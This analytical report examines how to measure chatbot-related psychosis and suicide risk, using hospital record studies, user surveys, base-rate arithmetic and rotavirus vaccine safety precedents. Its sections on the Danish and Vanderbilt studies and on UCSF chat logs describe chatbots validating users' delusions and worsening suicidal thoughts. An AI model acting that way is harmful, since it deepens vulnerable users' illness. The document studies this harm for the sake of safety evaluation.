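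Drug regulators rarely know how many people took a drug or what share of reactions are reported. They can partly compensate for this with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The analyst sorts every report in the database into a two-by-two table.

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
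| The drug in question | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose a database has 1,000 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention seizures, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which mention seizures. Seizures appear in 3% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the rest, so the PRR is 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 8.6. Analysts commonly treat a PRR of at least 2, with at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, as a signal worth investigating.

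The method works well for this purpose because many distortions cancel out. If doctors report only 6% of reactions of every kind, both shares stay the same. But a PRR of 6 doesn't mean the drug makes seizures six times as likely, because the formula doesn't include how many people took it.

For the same reason, the PRR can't measure a decline. If the manufacturer improves the drug so that every side effect becomes half as common, the 30 reports of seizures fall to 15 and the 970 others to 485. Seizures still make up 3% of the reports, and the PRR is still 6. If instead the drug stays the same but a television programme about nausea prompts 1,000 extra reports, seizures make up 30 of 2,000 reports, or 1.5%, and the PRR drops to 3 even though seizures are as common as before.

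Nobody can fill in the table for chatbots. The FDA's database covers thousands of drugs and every kind of reaction, in a standard vocabulary, but the Human Line accounts all concern harm to mental health, so there is nothing to enter for *b* and *d*. ChatGPT's 68% share of the accounts may simply reflect its market share, as Morrin and colleagues note. The form's design may also affect the split. The version for relatives and friends lists ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI by name, but anyone reporting on Claude or Gemini has to choose "other" and type the name.

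The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms from AI, covers more products but has no consistent unit. It counts the death of Adam Raine as one incident and OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of crisis or dependence as another. The number of incidents is therefore almost no guide to the number of people harmed.

### Extending the Yellow Card scheme to chatbots

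Several researchers want a proper reporting system. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central platform, modelled on the Yellow Card scheme, where users, teachers and therapists could flag new kinds of harm. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest adapting the scheme itself. They want regulators to mandate a process in which clinicians report cases, researchers and developers use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators check that it has been fixed.

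The scheme already accepts reports about some software. Under MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* guidance, a mental health product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and sufficient functionality. The MHRA judges this mainly by how the manufacturer describes and promotes the product. Manufacturers of such devices must report serious incidents, and MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions.

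ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that OpenAI doesn't market as a treatment. The same reply to the same suicidal user could therefore be a reportable incident if it came from a therapy app but not if it came from ChatGPT. The guidance leaves a little room for argument, because it allows the MHRA to consider how people actually use a product, and many people use ChatGPT for emotional support. Still, the MHRA would probably need a clearer rule to require reports from OpenAI.

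In September 2026 a UK commission on AI in healthcare recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme and updating the definition of a medical device, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Because the commission's subject was healthcare, its recommendations don't settle what should happen with general chatbots. Another obstacle is that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI devices, according to the commission's research as reported in Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

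A British scheme would also miss most of the known cases, because about 69% of the Human Line accounts came from North America and only 14% from all of Europe. In the US, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) lists the lack of incident reporting for commercial chatbots among the obstacles to learning about their risks.

Moore and colleagues suggest that developers share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. Such cases could help explain why some users recover and others don't, which a collection limited to people who came to harm can't do. But if each developer decides for itself what counts as borderline, a change in its definition could again be mistaken for a change in the harm.

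### What a report would need to contain

Harm reports can give early warning if they name the product and describe what went wrong. To help judge whether a newer model is safer, they would need other details, most of which the Human Line form for relatives and friends doesn't collect.

| Information | On the form? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | No, only the platform | Links the harm to the old model or the new one |
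| Date the harm began | Yes, as free text | Gives each period's cases the same time to arrive |
| Duration and intensity of use | No separate question | Shows whether harm now takes more exposure than before |
| Transcript, shared with consent | No | Lets raters judge the replies themselves |

The model version is hard to record. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take a "technological history", asking which systems a patient uses, for how long, at what times of day and with what effect on sleep and work. Their list doesn't include the version, and most patients wouldn't know it. OpenAI changed GPT-5 substantially on 3 October 2025 without changing its name. In the 64 Human Line accounts that said how long the person had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months, long enough for ChatGPT's default model to change more than once.

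The chatbot app could attach the exact model version and date to every reply in an exported conversation. Raters could then see which model was in use when the delusion started and which models made it worse. They could also check whether the chatbot had validated a belief, instead of relying on a frightened relative's memory.

Transcripts are hard to anonymise and require consent, which someone who is still delusional may not be able to give meaningfully. Someone who has recovered may have deleted the conversation. A scheme that accepted only reports with transcripts would miss many real cases, so it would have to accept reports with and without them and count the two separately.

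A single authentic transcript from a developer's new model would disprove a claim that the model no longer told users they had been chosen for a secret mission. No number of transcripts could disprove a claim that such replies had become 65% rarer, unless someone also knew how many users there were and what share of cases were reported to the project.

Researchers could estimate that share by searching for cases independently and checking how many had been reported, the method used by the studies in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. If a hospital searched its records and found 50 patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot, and the scheme had received reports on three of them, the reporting rate there would be 6%. The hospital would have to repeat the search every year or so, because publicity from a lawsuit or documentary could change the rate.

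## Chatbot-related psychosis in hospital records

Psychiatrists in Denmark and Tennessee have searched hospital records for patients whose illness involved a chatbot. Such records have some advantages over voluntary reports, because a clinician has examined each patient and the hospital knows how many patients it treated. But a case is counted only if the chatbot comes up in conversation and a clinician records it. The counts therefore can't yet show whether chatbots are making more or fewer people ill than a year ago.

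### The searches in Denmark and Tennessee

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, studied the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings generated by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients.

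Two of the researchers read these notes and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions worsened in 11 of them. Six patients had asked a chatbot about methods of self-injury or had suicidal thoughts that it seemed to worsen, and five patients with eating disorders used one to count calories obsessively. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

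The American study is larger and concerns only psychosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 73 patients left, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

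Of the 28 patients with chatbot-related psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Another possible reason is that clinicians usually take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time, and so are more likely to hear about a chatbot.

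People can have psychiatric problems before their first psychotic episode. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, amplified existing symptoms in 18, and become the subject of the delusion in six.

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but growth in the number of ChatGPT users or in clinicians' awareness might. Those months include both GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models that replaced it, so the 24 cases can't be used to test OpenAI's claim about its October 2025 update. By the formula applied earlier to Anthropic's conversations, detecting a halving would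 take about 46 cases from before the change. At about one case a month, that is nearly four years of records.

### Whether the Vanderbilt figure matches OpenAI's

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure "converges with evidence provided by OpenAI", meaning its estimates for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The numbers are similar, but they are shares of different things.

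| | What it counts | Divided by | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seems to have worsened | All mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
| Denmark, delusions only | Patients whose delusions a chatbot seems to have worsened | All psychiatric patients | 34 months | 0.020% |
| Denmark, all harms | Patients with any potentially harmful consequence | All psychiatric patients | 34 months | 0.070% |
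| OpenAI, users | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All active users | One week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI, messages | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All messages | Not stated | 0.01% |

The Danish total for all harms, which includes eating disorders, equals OpenAI's figure for users. This is a coincidence, and the similarity between 0.013% of patients and 0.01% of messages is no more meaningful.

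Bergson and colleagues also mistakenly describe their 0.013% as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". They limited the 28 cases to patients with such a diagnosis, but they divided by all 215,712 patients who received mental health care, including people with depression or anxiety. If 5% of those patients had a psychosis diagnosis, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group, 20 times the published figure. If 2% had one, the share would be 0.65%.

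The two figures also cover different periods. Symptoms in the Human Line accounts lasted a median of four months. If the Vanderbilt cases lasted as long, fewer than three of the 28 would have been under way at any one time, or about 0.0013% of the patients. OpenAI's weekly figure for users is more than 50 times as high. The true gap is smaller, because the 215,712 patients were not all in treatment at once, but correcting for this would require knowing how many were in treatment in a typical week.

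Psychiatric patients are also far more likely to be psychotic than the average ChatGPT user. If the two figures measured the same thing, Vanderbilt's should be much higher than OpenAI's, but it is less than a fifth as large. This is probably because OpenAI counts anyone whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, while Vanderbilt counts patients whose clinician recorded that a chatbot had made things worse, so both figures could be accurate but neither confirms the other.

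The two hospital studies are easier to compare. They found worsened delusions or psychosis in 11 patients (0.020%) and 28 patients (0.013%), respectively. With counts this small, chance could explain the difference in rates.

### Cases that nobody asks about

Doctors in the Danish service don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the researchers mostly found patients who had happened to bring one up. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study from a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Those respondents came from the general population or already used chatbots, and use was lower in the early part of the Danish study. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be 2,700 people, and the notes mention chatbot use by 126.

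*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of language models, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it. The clinician then can't tell whether the chatbot supported or challenged the delusion.

The same gap affects how Bergson and colleagues sorted their patients. Some of the 28 with delusions about AI may have been talking to a chatbot but were never asked about it. If all 28 had been, the number of chatbot-related cases would double to 56 with no increase in the number of people who were ill.

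Some cases are hard to classify even with good notes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient for whom the chatbot was one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. Hospitals might differ on whether to count such a patient. At Vanderbilt, two raters agreed on 86.1% of their classifications, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

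Staff awareness also changes over time. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase in entries about potentially harmful chatbot use in the Danish notes, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff knowing more about the technology. He also thinks the cases found are only "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible but doesn't show whether the total number of cases is growing.

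Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt searched the records after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI. This may make the hospital unrepresentative, because a hospital whose staff had not noticed an increase would have had less reason to search. Clinicians who have seen one such patient are also more likely to ask later patients about chatbots.

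Many more clinicians may soon start asking patients about their AI use. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should check regularly how patients use AI, and Carroll's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* describes similar advice from *JAMA Psychiatry*. Asking is good for patients, but it will disrupt any trend in the records. If a routine question raised the share of cases recorded from 10% to 60% while a safer chatbot halved the true number, the notes would show three times as many cases as before. Dropping the question later would have the opposite effect.

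Mentions of harmless chatbot use offer a partial check, since greater awareness of chatbots should increase those too. If harmful and harmless mentions both tripled, awareness or wider use could explain the whole rise in harmful mentions. This check would fail if news stories about delusions led clinicians to record only the harmful cases.

A better solution is for a hospital to ask every patient with psychosis the same questions, including whether they used a chatbot, which one, and how much, and to record "no" as well as "yes". The denominator is then the number of patients who answered. The hospital could compare later years with one another, but not with the years before it began asking.

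### What clinicians told the New York Times

More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experience with chatbots, and the newspaper published the results in January 2026. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes their accounts as overwhelmingly negative, though they included some benefits, such as practising skills between sessions.

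A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Bergson and colleagues found only 28 such patients across the whole medical center in more than three years. The psychologist may see an unusual number of people with delusions, but the search of the notes probably also missed many cases.

A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, said that chatbot use had intensified delusions in two of the roughly 30 people facing violent felony charges whom she evaluated in a year. Unlike most of these accounts, hers includes the total number of people evaluated. But two out of 30 is consistent with a true share from about 1% to 22%, and people who face such charges and need a psychiatric evaluation are a very unusual group.

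The survey is good evidence that clinicians in different places are seeing these cases. It can't provide a rate, because a clinician with a striking case is probably more likely to talk to a reporter than one who has seen nothing unusual.

A smaller survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that in early 2026, 31 of 93 members said yes when asked whether AI had influenced the beliefs or symptoms of a patient they had treated. The published summary instead describes these 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health. A clinician could easily have met such a person without seeing a chatbot influence anyone's symptoms.

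To measure a trend, researchers would need to ask the same clinicians the same questions repeatedly. They could ask, for example, how many new patients with psychosis each clinician saw last month and how many of those patients had used a chatbot heavily before falling ill.

### How many cases would occur by coincidence

Studies from before the chatbot era make it possible to estimate the base rate of psychosis among ChatGPT's users. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined estimates from many countries and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years among adults aged 18 to 64. (One person-year is one person followed for one year.)

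If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had the same risk, the expected number of new cases in a year would be:

1,200,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 320,000

That is more than 6,000 a week. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate, 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, gives 264,000 to 380,000 cases a year. The individual estimates vary far more, from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States. In one study of six countries, the rate was 44.2 among people aged 18 to 24 and 5.5 among those aged 60 to 64, so a young user base would have more cases than the average suggests.

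The same calculation works for suicide. The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year, or more than 2,000 a week. Many of them would have used ChatGPT within days of their deaths, even if it had no influence on them.

The blogger Andy Masley has argued that stories of chatbot users becoming psychotic are therefore to be expected at this scale. The numbers support this argument. The Human Line Project's collection includes 102 accounts with delusions. If one in 3,000 of the year's coincidental cases had led to a report, the project would have received about that many, so the number of stories is poor evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

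A man could by chance become delusional in the same month that he used ChatGPT a lot, but chance doesn't easily explain why Brooks's delusion consisted largely of claims that ChatGPT had made to him, or why it ended soon after another chatbot contradicted them.

A chatbot can also harm a patient who would have become ill anyway. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a psychiatrist raises the possibility that chatbots make such patients ill sooner or more severely. UCSF researchers studied the chat logs of a woman who had no history of psychosis but was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. In the logs, ChatGPT told her that a full download of her dead brother's consciousness was impossible, but it also reflected her delusions back to her.

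Large base rates do not show that chatbots are safe, either. If ChatGPT caused 10,000 new cases a year, they would be undetectable because the estimate of the 320,000 cases that would happen anyway is too uncertain.

### An estimate from blog readers

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog to estimate how many cases of psychosis chatbots contribute to. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports 4,156 responses from people who didn't know the topic in advance. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases.

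Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends. The respondents would then know 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, so 77 cases would be about one in 8,000. He treated this as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to one in 10,000.

His stricter estimate depends on the descriptions that respondents gave. He could classify 66, and judged that six of those didn't involve psychosis at all. The other 60 fell into four groups:

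| Person described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Not previously psychotic, but had major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, became somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factors, became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, counts under the strict definition, which gives one case per 100,000 people a year.

Alexander tested the method on facts with known rates by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey estimates were 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 people was a reasonable assumption. But delusions are harder to count than names, because people often hide them or lose touch with their friends as they become ill, so the survey may miss many cases. It may also include false ones, since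 the respondents were not making professional diagnoses.

The strict estimate is especially uncertain because it rests on six people. Allowing only for chance, six cases among 623,400 people are consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 48,000 to one in 280,000. "No known risk factors" means only that the respondent didn't mention any. If the cases built up over two years instead of one, both yearly rates would be half as high.

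Alexander's readers are richer, more educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he says he doesn't know which way this biases the result. He offers the figures only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and he knew of no other attempt when he made it. The figures cover the people in his readers' circles, some of whom never use a chatbot, so the rate among chatbot users would be higher.

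The Danish study allows a rough comparison because it covers the psychiatric service of a whole region, with 1.4 million residents. Over the study's 34 months, the strict estimate of one case per 100,000 people a year would produce about 40 cases there, and the looser estimate of one in 10,000 would produce about 400. The search found 11 patients with worsened delusions, some of whom may have been ill for years. The strict estimate could still easily be right, since clinicians rarely asked about chatbots and few people used them at first. The looser estimate is harder to test against hospital records because it includes people who have merely become eccentric, and they seldom need a psychiatrist.

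### Why national statistics can't settle the question

Suppose that everyone in a country uses chatbots, and that the chatbots cause one new case of psychosis per 100,000 people a year in addition to the usual 26.6. If developers halve the number of cases chatbots cause, the total falls from 27.6 to 27.1, a drop of 1.8%. If only half the population uses chatbots, the drop is 0.9%.

In a country of 10 million people, halving chatbot-related psychosis would reduce new psychosis cases from about 2,760 to 2,710 a year. A count of that size typically varies by about 50 by chance alone, so the improvement would be undetectable in any single year.

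Chance matters less in a larger country, but changes in diagnosis and record-keeping can still hide the effect. Jongsma and colleagues found a pooled rate of psychotic disorders not linked to mood of 17.4 per 100,000 in studies that counted patients at first contact with a service, and 90.9 in studies based on population registers. A modest change in how a country records its patients could therefore outweigh a change of under 2%.

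Flat statistics are consistent with the harm having halved, stayed the same or doubled. If chatbot-related psychosis doubled from one to two cases per 100,000, total psychosis cases would rise by only 3.6%. Suicide figures are no more sensitive. If chatbots caused 1,000 deaths a year in addition to the 108,000 expected among ChatGPT's users, preventing 500 of them would lower the total by less than 0.5%.

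National statistics could still rule out a very large effect. In Alexander's survey, 25 of the 60 people had no earlier psychotic illness, had become psychotic or eccentric, and had either major risk factors or full psychosis. If all 25 counted as new cases, his looser estimate would imply about 4.2 new cases per 100,000 people. That would raise the usual incidence by 16%, which a country with consistent records should be able to detect.

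If the incidence of psychosis stayed within 5% of its level before chatbots, and nothing else was pushing it down, chatbots could be causing at most about 1.3 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Among 1.2 billion users, that could still be 16,000 cases a year.

Incidence also excludes people who were already ill, although chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in most of the Vanderbilt cases. For these patients, a safer chatbot might shorten an episode or prevent a relapse. A health service would have to look for that improvement in readmissions and days in hospital, because the number of new cases might not change.

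## Drug-safety precedents

RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, caused a bowel obstruction in about one recipient in 10,000. National hospital figures barely changed, but researchers detected the harm, and over the next 15 years they gathered good evidence that one of the vaccines that replaced RotaShield causes the obstruction far less often. Chatbot developers now similarly claim that their newer models cause rare harms less often. The FDA faced a different problem with antidepressants, because the companies that tested them on young people had labelled suicidal events inconsistently. It had outside experts relabel the events before it compared the drugs with placebo.

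### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and in the 1990s it sent about 50,000 young American children to hospital each year. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against it, on 31 August 1998.

There had been a hint of trouble before that. In intussusception, one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that 27 early trials of rotavirus vaccines found 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and trials of this size could hardly have settled the matter, because a vaccine that causes one extra case per 10,000 infants would cause only about one extra case among 10,054. The FDA approved the vaccine with intussusception on its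 label as a possible side effect.

By 7 July 1999, VAERS, the US system for spontaneous reports about vaccines, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, which CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) lists individually. Of the 15 infants, 13 fell ill after their first dose and 12 fell ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery to free the bowel, and all recovered. In the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004).

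### Observed and expected cases

Some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so CDC needed to know how many of the 15 cases would have happened anyway. An observed-versus-expected comparison answers this by multiplying the background rate by the time that people spent at risk. In New York, before the vaccine, the rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and the period of interest was the week after each dose:

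Expected cases = (51 / 100,000) × 1,500,000 × (7 / 365) ≈ 14.7

CDC put the expected number of cases at 14 to 16. Of the infants vaccinated before 1 June, 11 had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Taken at face value, the lower observed number made the vaccine look harmless.

Both numbers turned out to be wrong. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) summarises a workshop where researchers put the number of doses nearer 1 million and estimated that VAERS had received reports of only 47% of cases. With those figures, the expected number falls to about 10, and 11 reports imply about 23 cases. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of illnesses that had begun before mid-August, so reporting was probably even less complete in July. CDC knew that many cases go unreported and treated the 11 reports as a warning.

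The comparison is sensitive mainly because the risk period is short. Suppose a vaccine causes 10 extra cases per 100,000 infants, all in the week after one dose. Only about one case would normally occur in that week, so the observed number is about 11 times the expected number. Over a whole year, 51 cases would normally occur, and the same 10 extra cases raise the total by just 20%.

The same arithmetic works for chatbots, but they have no equivalent of the week after a vaccine dose. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day is at risk all year, so the expected number of new psychosis cases among its users is as high as 320,000. Psychosis also often develops gradually, so even its starting date may be uncertain. CDC says RotaShield's side effect was detected because the illness was distinctive, followed soon after the dose and was frequent enough for the available tools to pick up, and that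 harms with a delayed or gradual onset are harder to evaluate. For chatbots, a narrower period could be the first month after a person starts using one, or the first month after the developer switches on a feature such as memory. An analyst would then need to know when each person started using the chatbot or feature and when each patient fell ill.

### From suspicion to controlled studies

CDC recommended suspending RotaShield on 16 July 1999, before it had firm evidence that the vaccine caused intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. At a Californian health plan, the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who never received the vaccine. But the higher rate was based on one case, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. A similar rate in Minnesota, 292, was based on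 three cases. CDC acknowledged that neither result was conclusive, but noted that rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so delaying vaccination would do little harm.

This was a reasonable standard for stopping, but it would be far too weak to support a claim of improvement. Similarly, a chatbot developer can be right to withdraw an update after a few alarming conversations, but a few months without any such conversations would not show that the replacement is safe.

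In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001), Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues then searched hospital records in 19 states for infants with intussusception and matched each with four healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospital. Of the 429 sick infants, 74 (17.2%) had received RotaShield, compared with 226 of the 1,763 healthy infants (12.8%). That gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 without allowing for the matching, but for days 3 to 14 after the first dose, the odds ratio was 21.7.

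A study that recorded only whether a child had ever received the vaccine would therefore have found a weak association that differences between families could easily explain. For the same reason, a hospital that asks psychotic patients about ChatGPT needs to find out when they used it.

According to Peter and Myers, infants from better-off homes were more likely to receive RotaShield and less likely to develop intussusception anyway, which would have hidden some of the harm. The bias probably runs the other way among chatbot users, because people who are lonely or can't sleep may use chatbots more and are also more likely to become ill. This bias is also harder to correct, because parents decided about the vaccine at most three times, while chatbot users decide every day how much to use the chatbot, partly based on how they feel.

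A second study followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations, 56,253 of whom had received RotaShield. The vaccinated infants were 30 times as likely to develop intussusception 3 to 7 days after the first dose. CDC first estimated one extra case per 2,500 to 5,000 infants. Experts at the workshop settled on about one in 10,000, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999.

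Hospital admissions for intussusception did not clearly rise while RotaShield was in use, so some researchers doubted the harm. A rise would have been hard to detect because only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine. At one extra case per 10,000 recipients, it would have added about 1.3 cases per 100,000 infants to a background of 51. Normal year-to-year variation could hide this 2.5% increase.

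The flat totals also raised the possibility that the vaccine had only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. If so, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases than others later on. Follow-up of the managed care group found equal risk after three weeks, which counts against this explanation. Psychiatrists have similarly raised the possibility that chatbots bring forward psychosis that would have happened anyway. Testing this would require following patients for years, because a person prone to psychosis may have a first episode at 19 or at 25.

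### Testing the next vaccine

When RotaShield was withdrawn, Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed a trial around RotaShield's side effect. The trial randomly assigned about 70,000 infants in 11 countries to receive RotaTeq or a placebo, and neither their parents nor the staff knew which.

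Merck set the criteria for stopping the trial in advance. A committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether each suspected case was really intussusception. An independent board then learned which group each infant belonged to, and could recommend stopping if the vaccinated group had significantly more cases. For example, if the first six cases had all been in vaccinated infants, the board would have had grounds to stop, since that would happen only 1.6% of the time with a harmless vaccine.

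Merck also specified that, for the trial to succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to exclude any value above 10. This was stricter than it sounds, because with 60,000 infants Merck expected only about eight cases in the 42 days after each dose. Four cases in each group would have met the criterion, but five in the vaccinated group and three in the placebo group would not. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered the stopping rule 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of CDC's estimates the simulation used.

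After 60,000 infants, the results of Merck's rotavirus vaccine trial did not yet meet the criterion for success, so Merck enrolled more, as its plan allowed. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reported 6 cases of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, among 34,035 vaccinated infants and 5 among 34,003 in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. The paper gives a relative risk of 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Simple division gives 1.2, but Merck's plan called for adjusting the estimate because the decision to enrol more infants depended on earlier results. A trial of Rotarix, GlaxoSmithKline's competing vaccine, enrolled 63,225 infants and found 6 cases in the vaccinated group and 7 in the placebo group within 31 days of a dose.

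Even trials this large left considerable uncertainty. The RotaTeq result amounts to 2.9 extra cases per 100,000 infants, with an interval of very roughly 16 fewer to 22 more. RotaShield's 10 extra cases per 100,000 fall well inside that interval. The separate stopping rule for the first week after each dose was more reassuring, because most of RotaShield's cases had occurred during that period.

A chatbot developer could copy much of Merck's vaccine trial by publishing its criteria before a release, letting an independent board see the results as they come in, and continuing until enough cases have accumulated. But Merck had a strong reason to commit itself, because it needed a licence to sell the vaccine. In May 2000 it presented the design to the FDA's outside advisers, who unanimously approved the criteria. No regulator approves each chatbot release, so a developer can choose its criteria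 after seeing the results, or skip the trial.

Merck also tested the final formulation of the vaccine, in a trial that took four years. A chatbot developer would replace its model several times in that period, sometimes without changing the name. It would also have difficulty matching the trial's follow-up. Study staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants. OpenAI usually can't tell whether a ChatGPT user who stops writing has recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

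### Searching for the remaining risk

Regulators asked for further studies after approval because the trials could not exclude a small risk. These studies used active surveillance, in which researchers systematically search the records of a defined population for an outcome instead of waiting for reports.

*Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014), a study for the FDA, searched data from three health plans, using billing and diagnosis codes to find possible cases of intussusception and medical records to confirm them. Among 507,874 infants who received a first dose of RotaTeq, it estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000, or 7.6 in all. *Rotavirus Vaccines* (Glass and Parashar, 2014) notes that the study found eight cases in the 21 days after the first dose, so by that estimate the vaccine caused nearly all of them.

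A parallel CDC programme followed children at six other health care organisations. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues, 2014) reported six cases of intussusception within a week of a Rotarix dose, compared with an expected 0.72. Six or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. For RotaTeq, it reported 8 cases compared with an expected 7.11, which is no clear increase, whereas the FDA's study had found one. The two studies' confidence intervals overlap, and Glass and Parashar conclude that both vaccines probably cause intussusception at a low rate.

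| Vaccine | Extra cases per 100,000 infants | Range |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield (Peter and Myers) | about 10 | 8 to 20 |
| RotaTeq (Yih and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Rotarix (Weintraub and colleagues) | 5.3 | 1.5 to 12 |

The first range is the experts' consensus, and the second is a 95% confidence interval. The third was calculated for this report from the six observed cases and accounts only for chance variation. RotaTeq's whole range lies below RotaShield's, which is good evidence that RotaTeq is safer in this respect. Rotarix is probably safer than RotaShield too, but their ranges overlap, so this study alone doesn't establish that.

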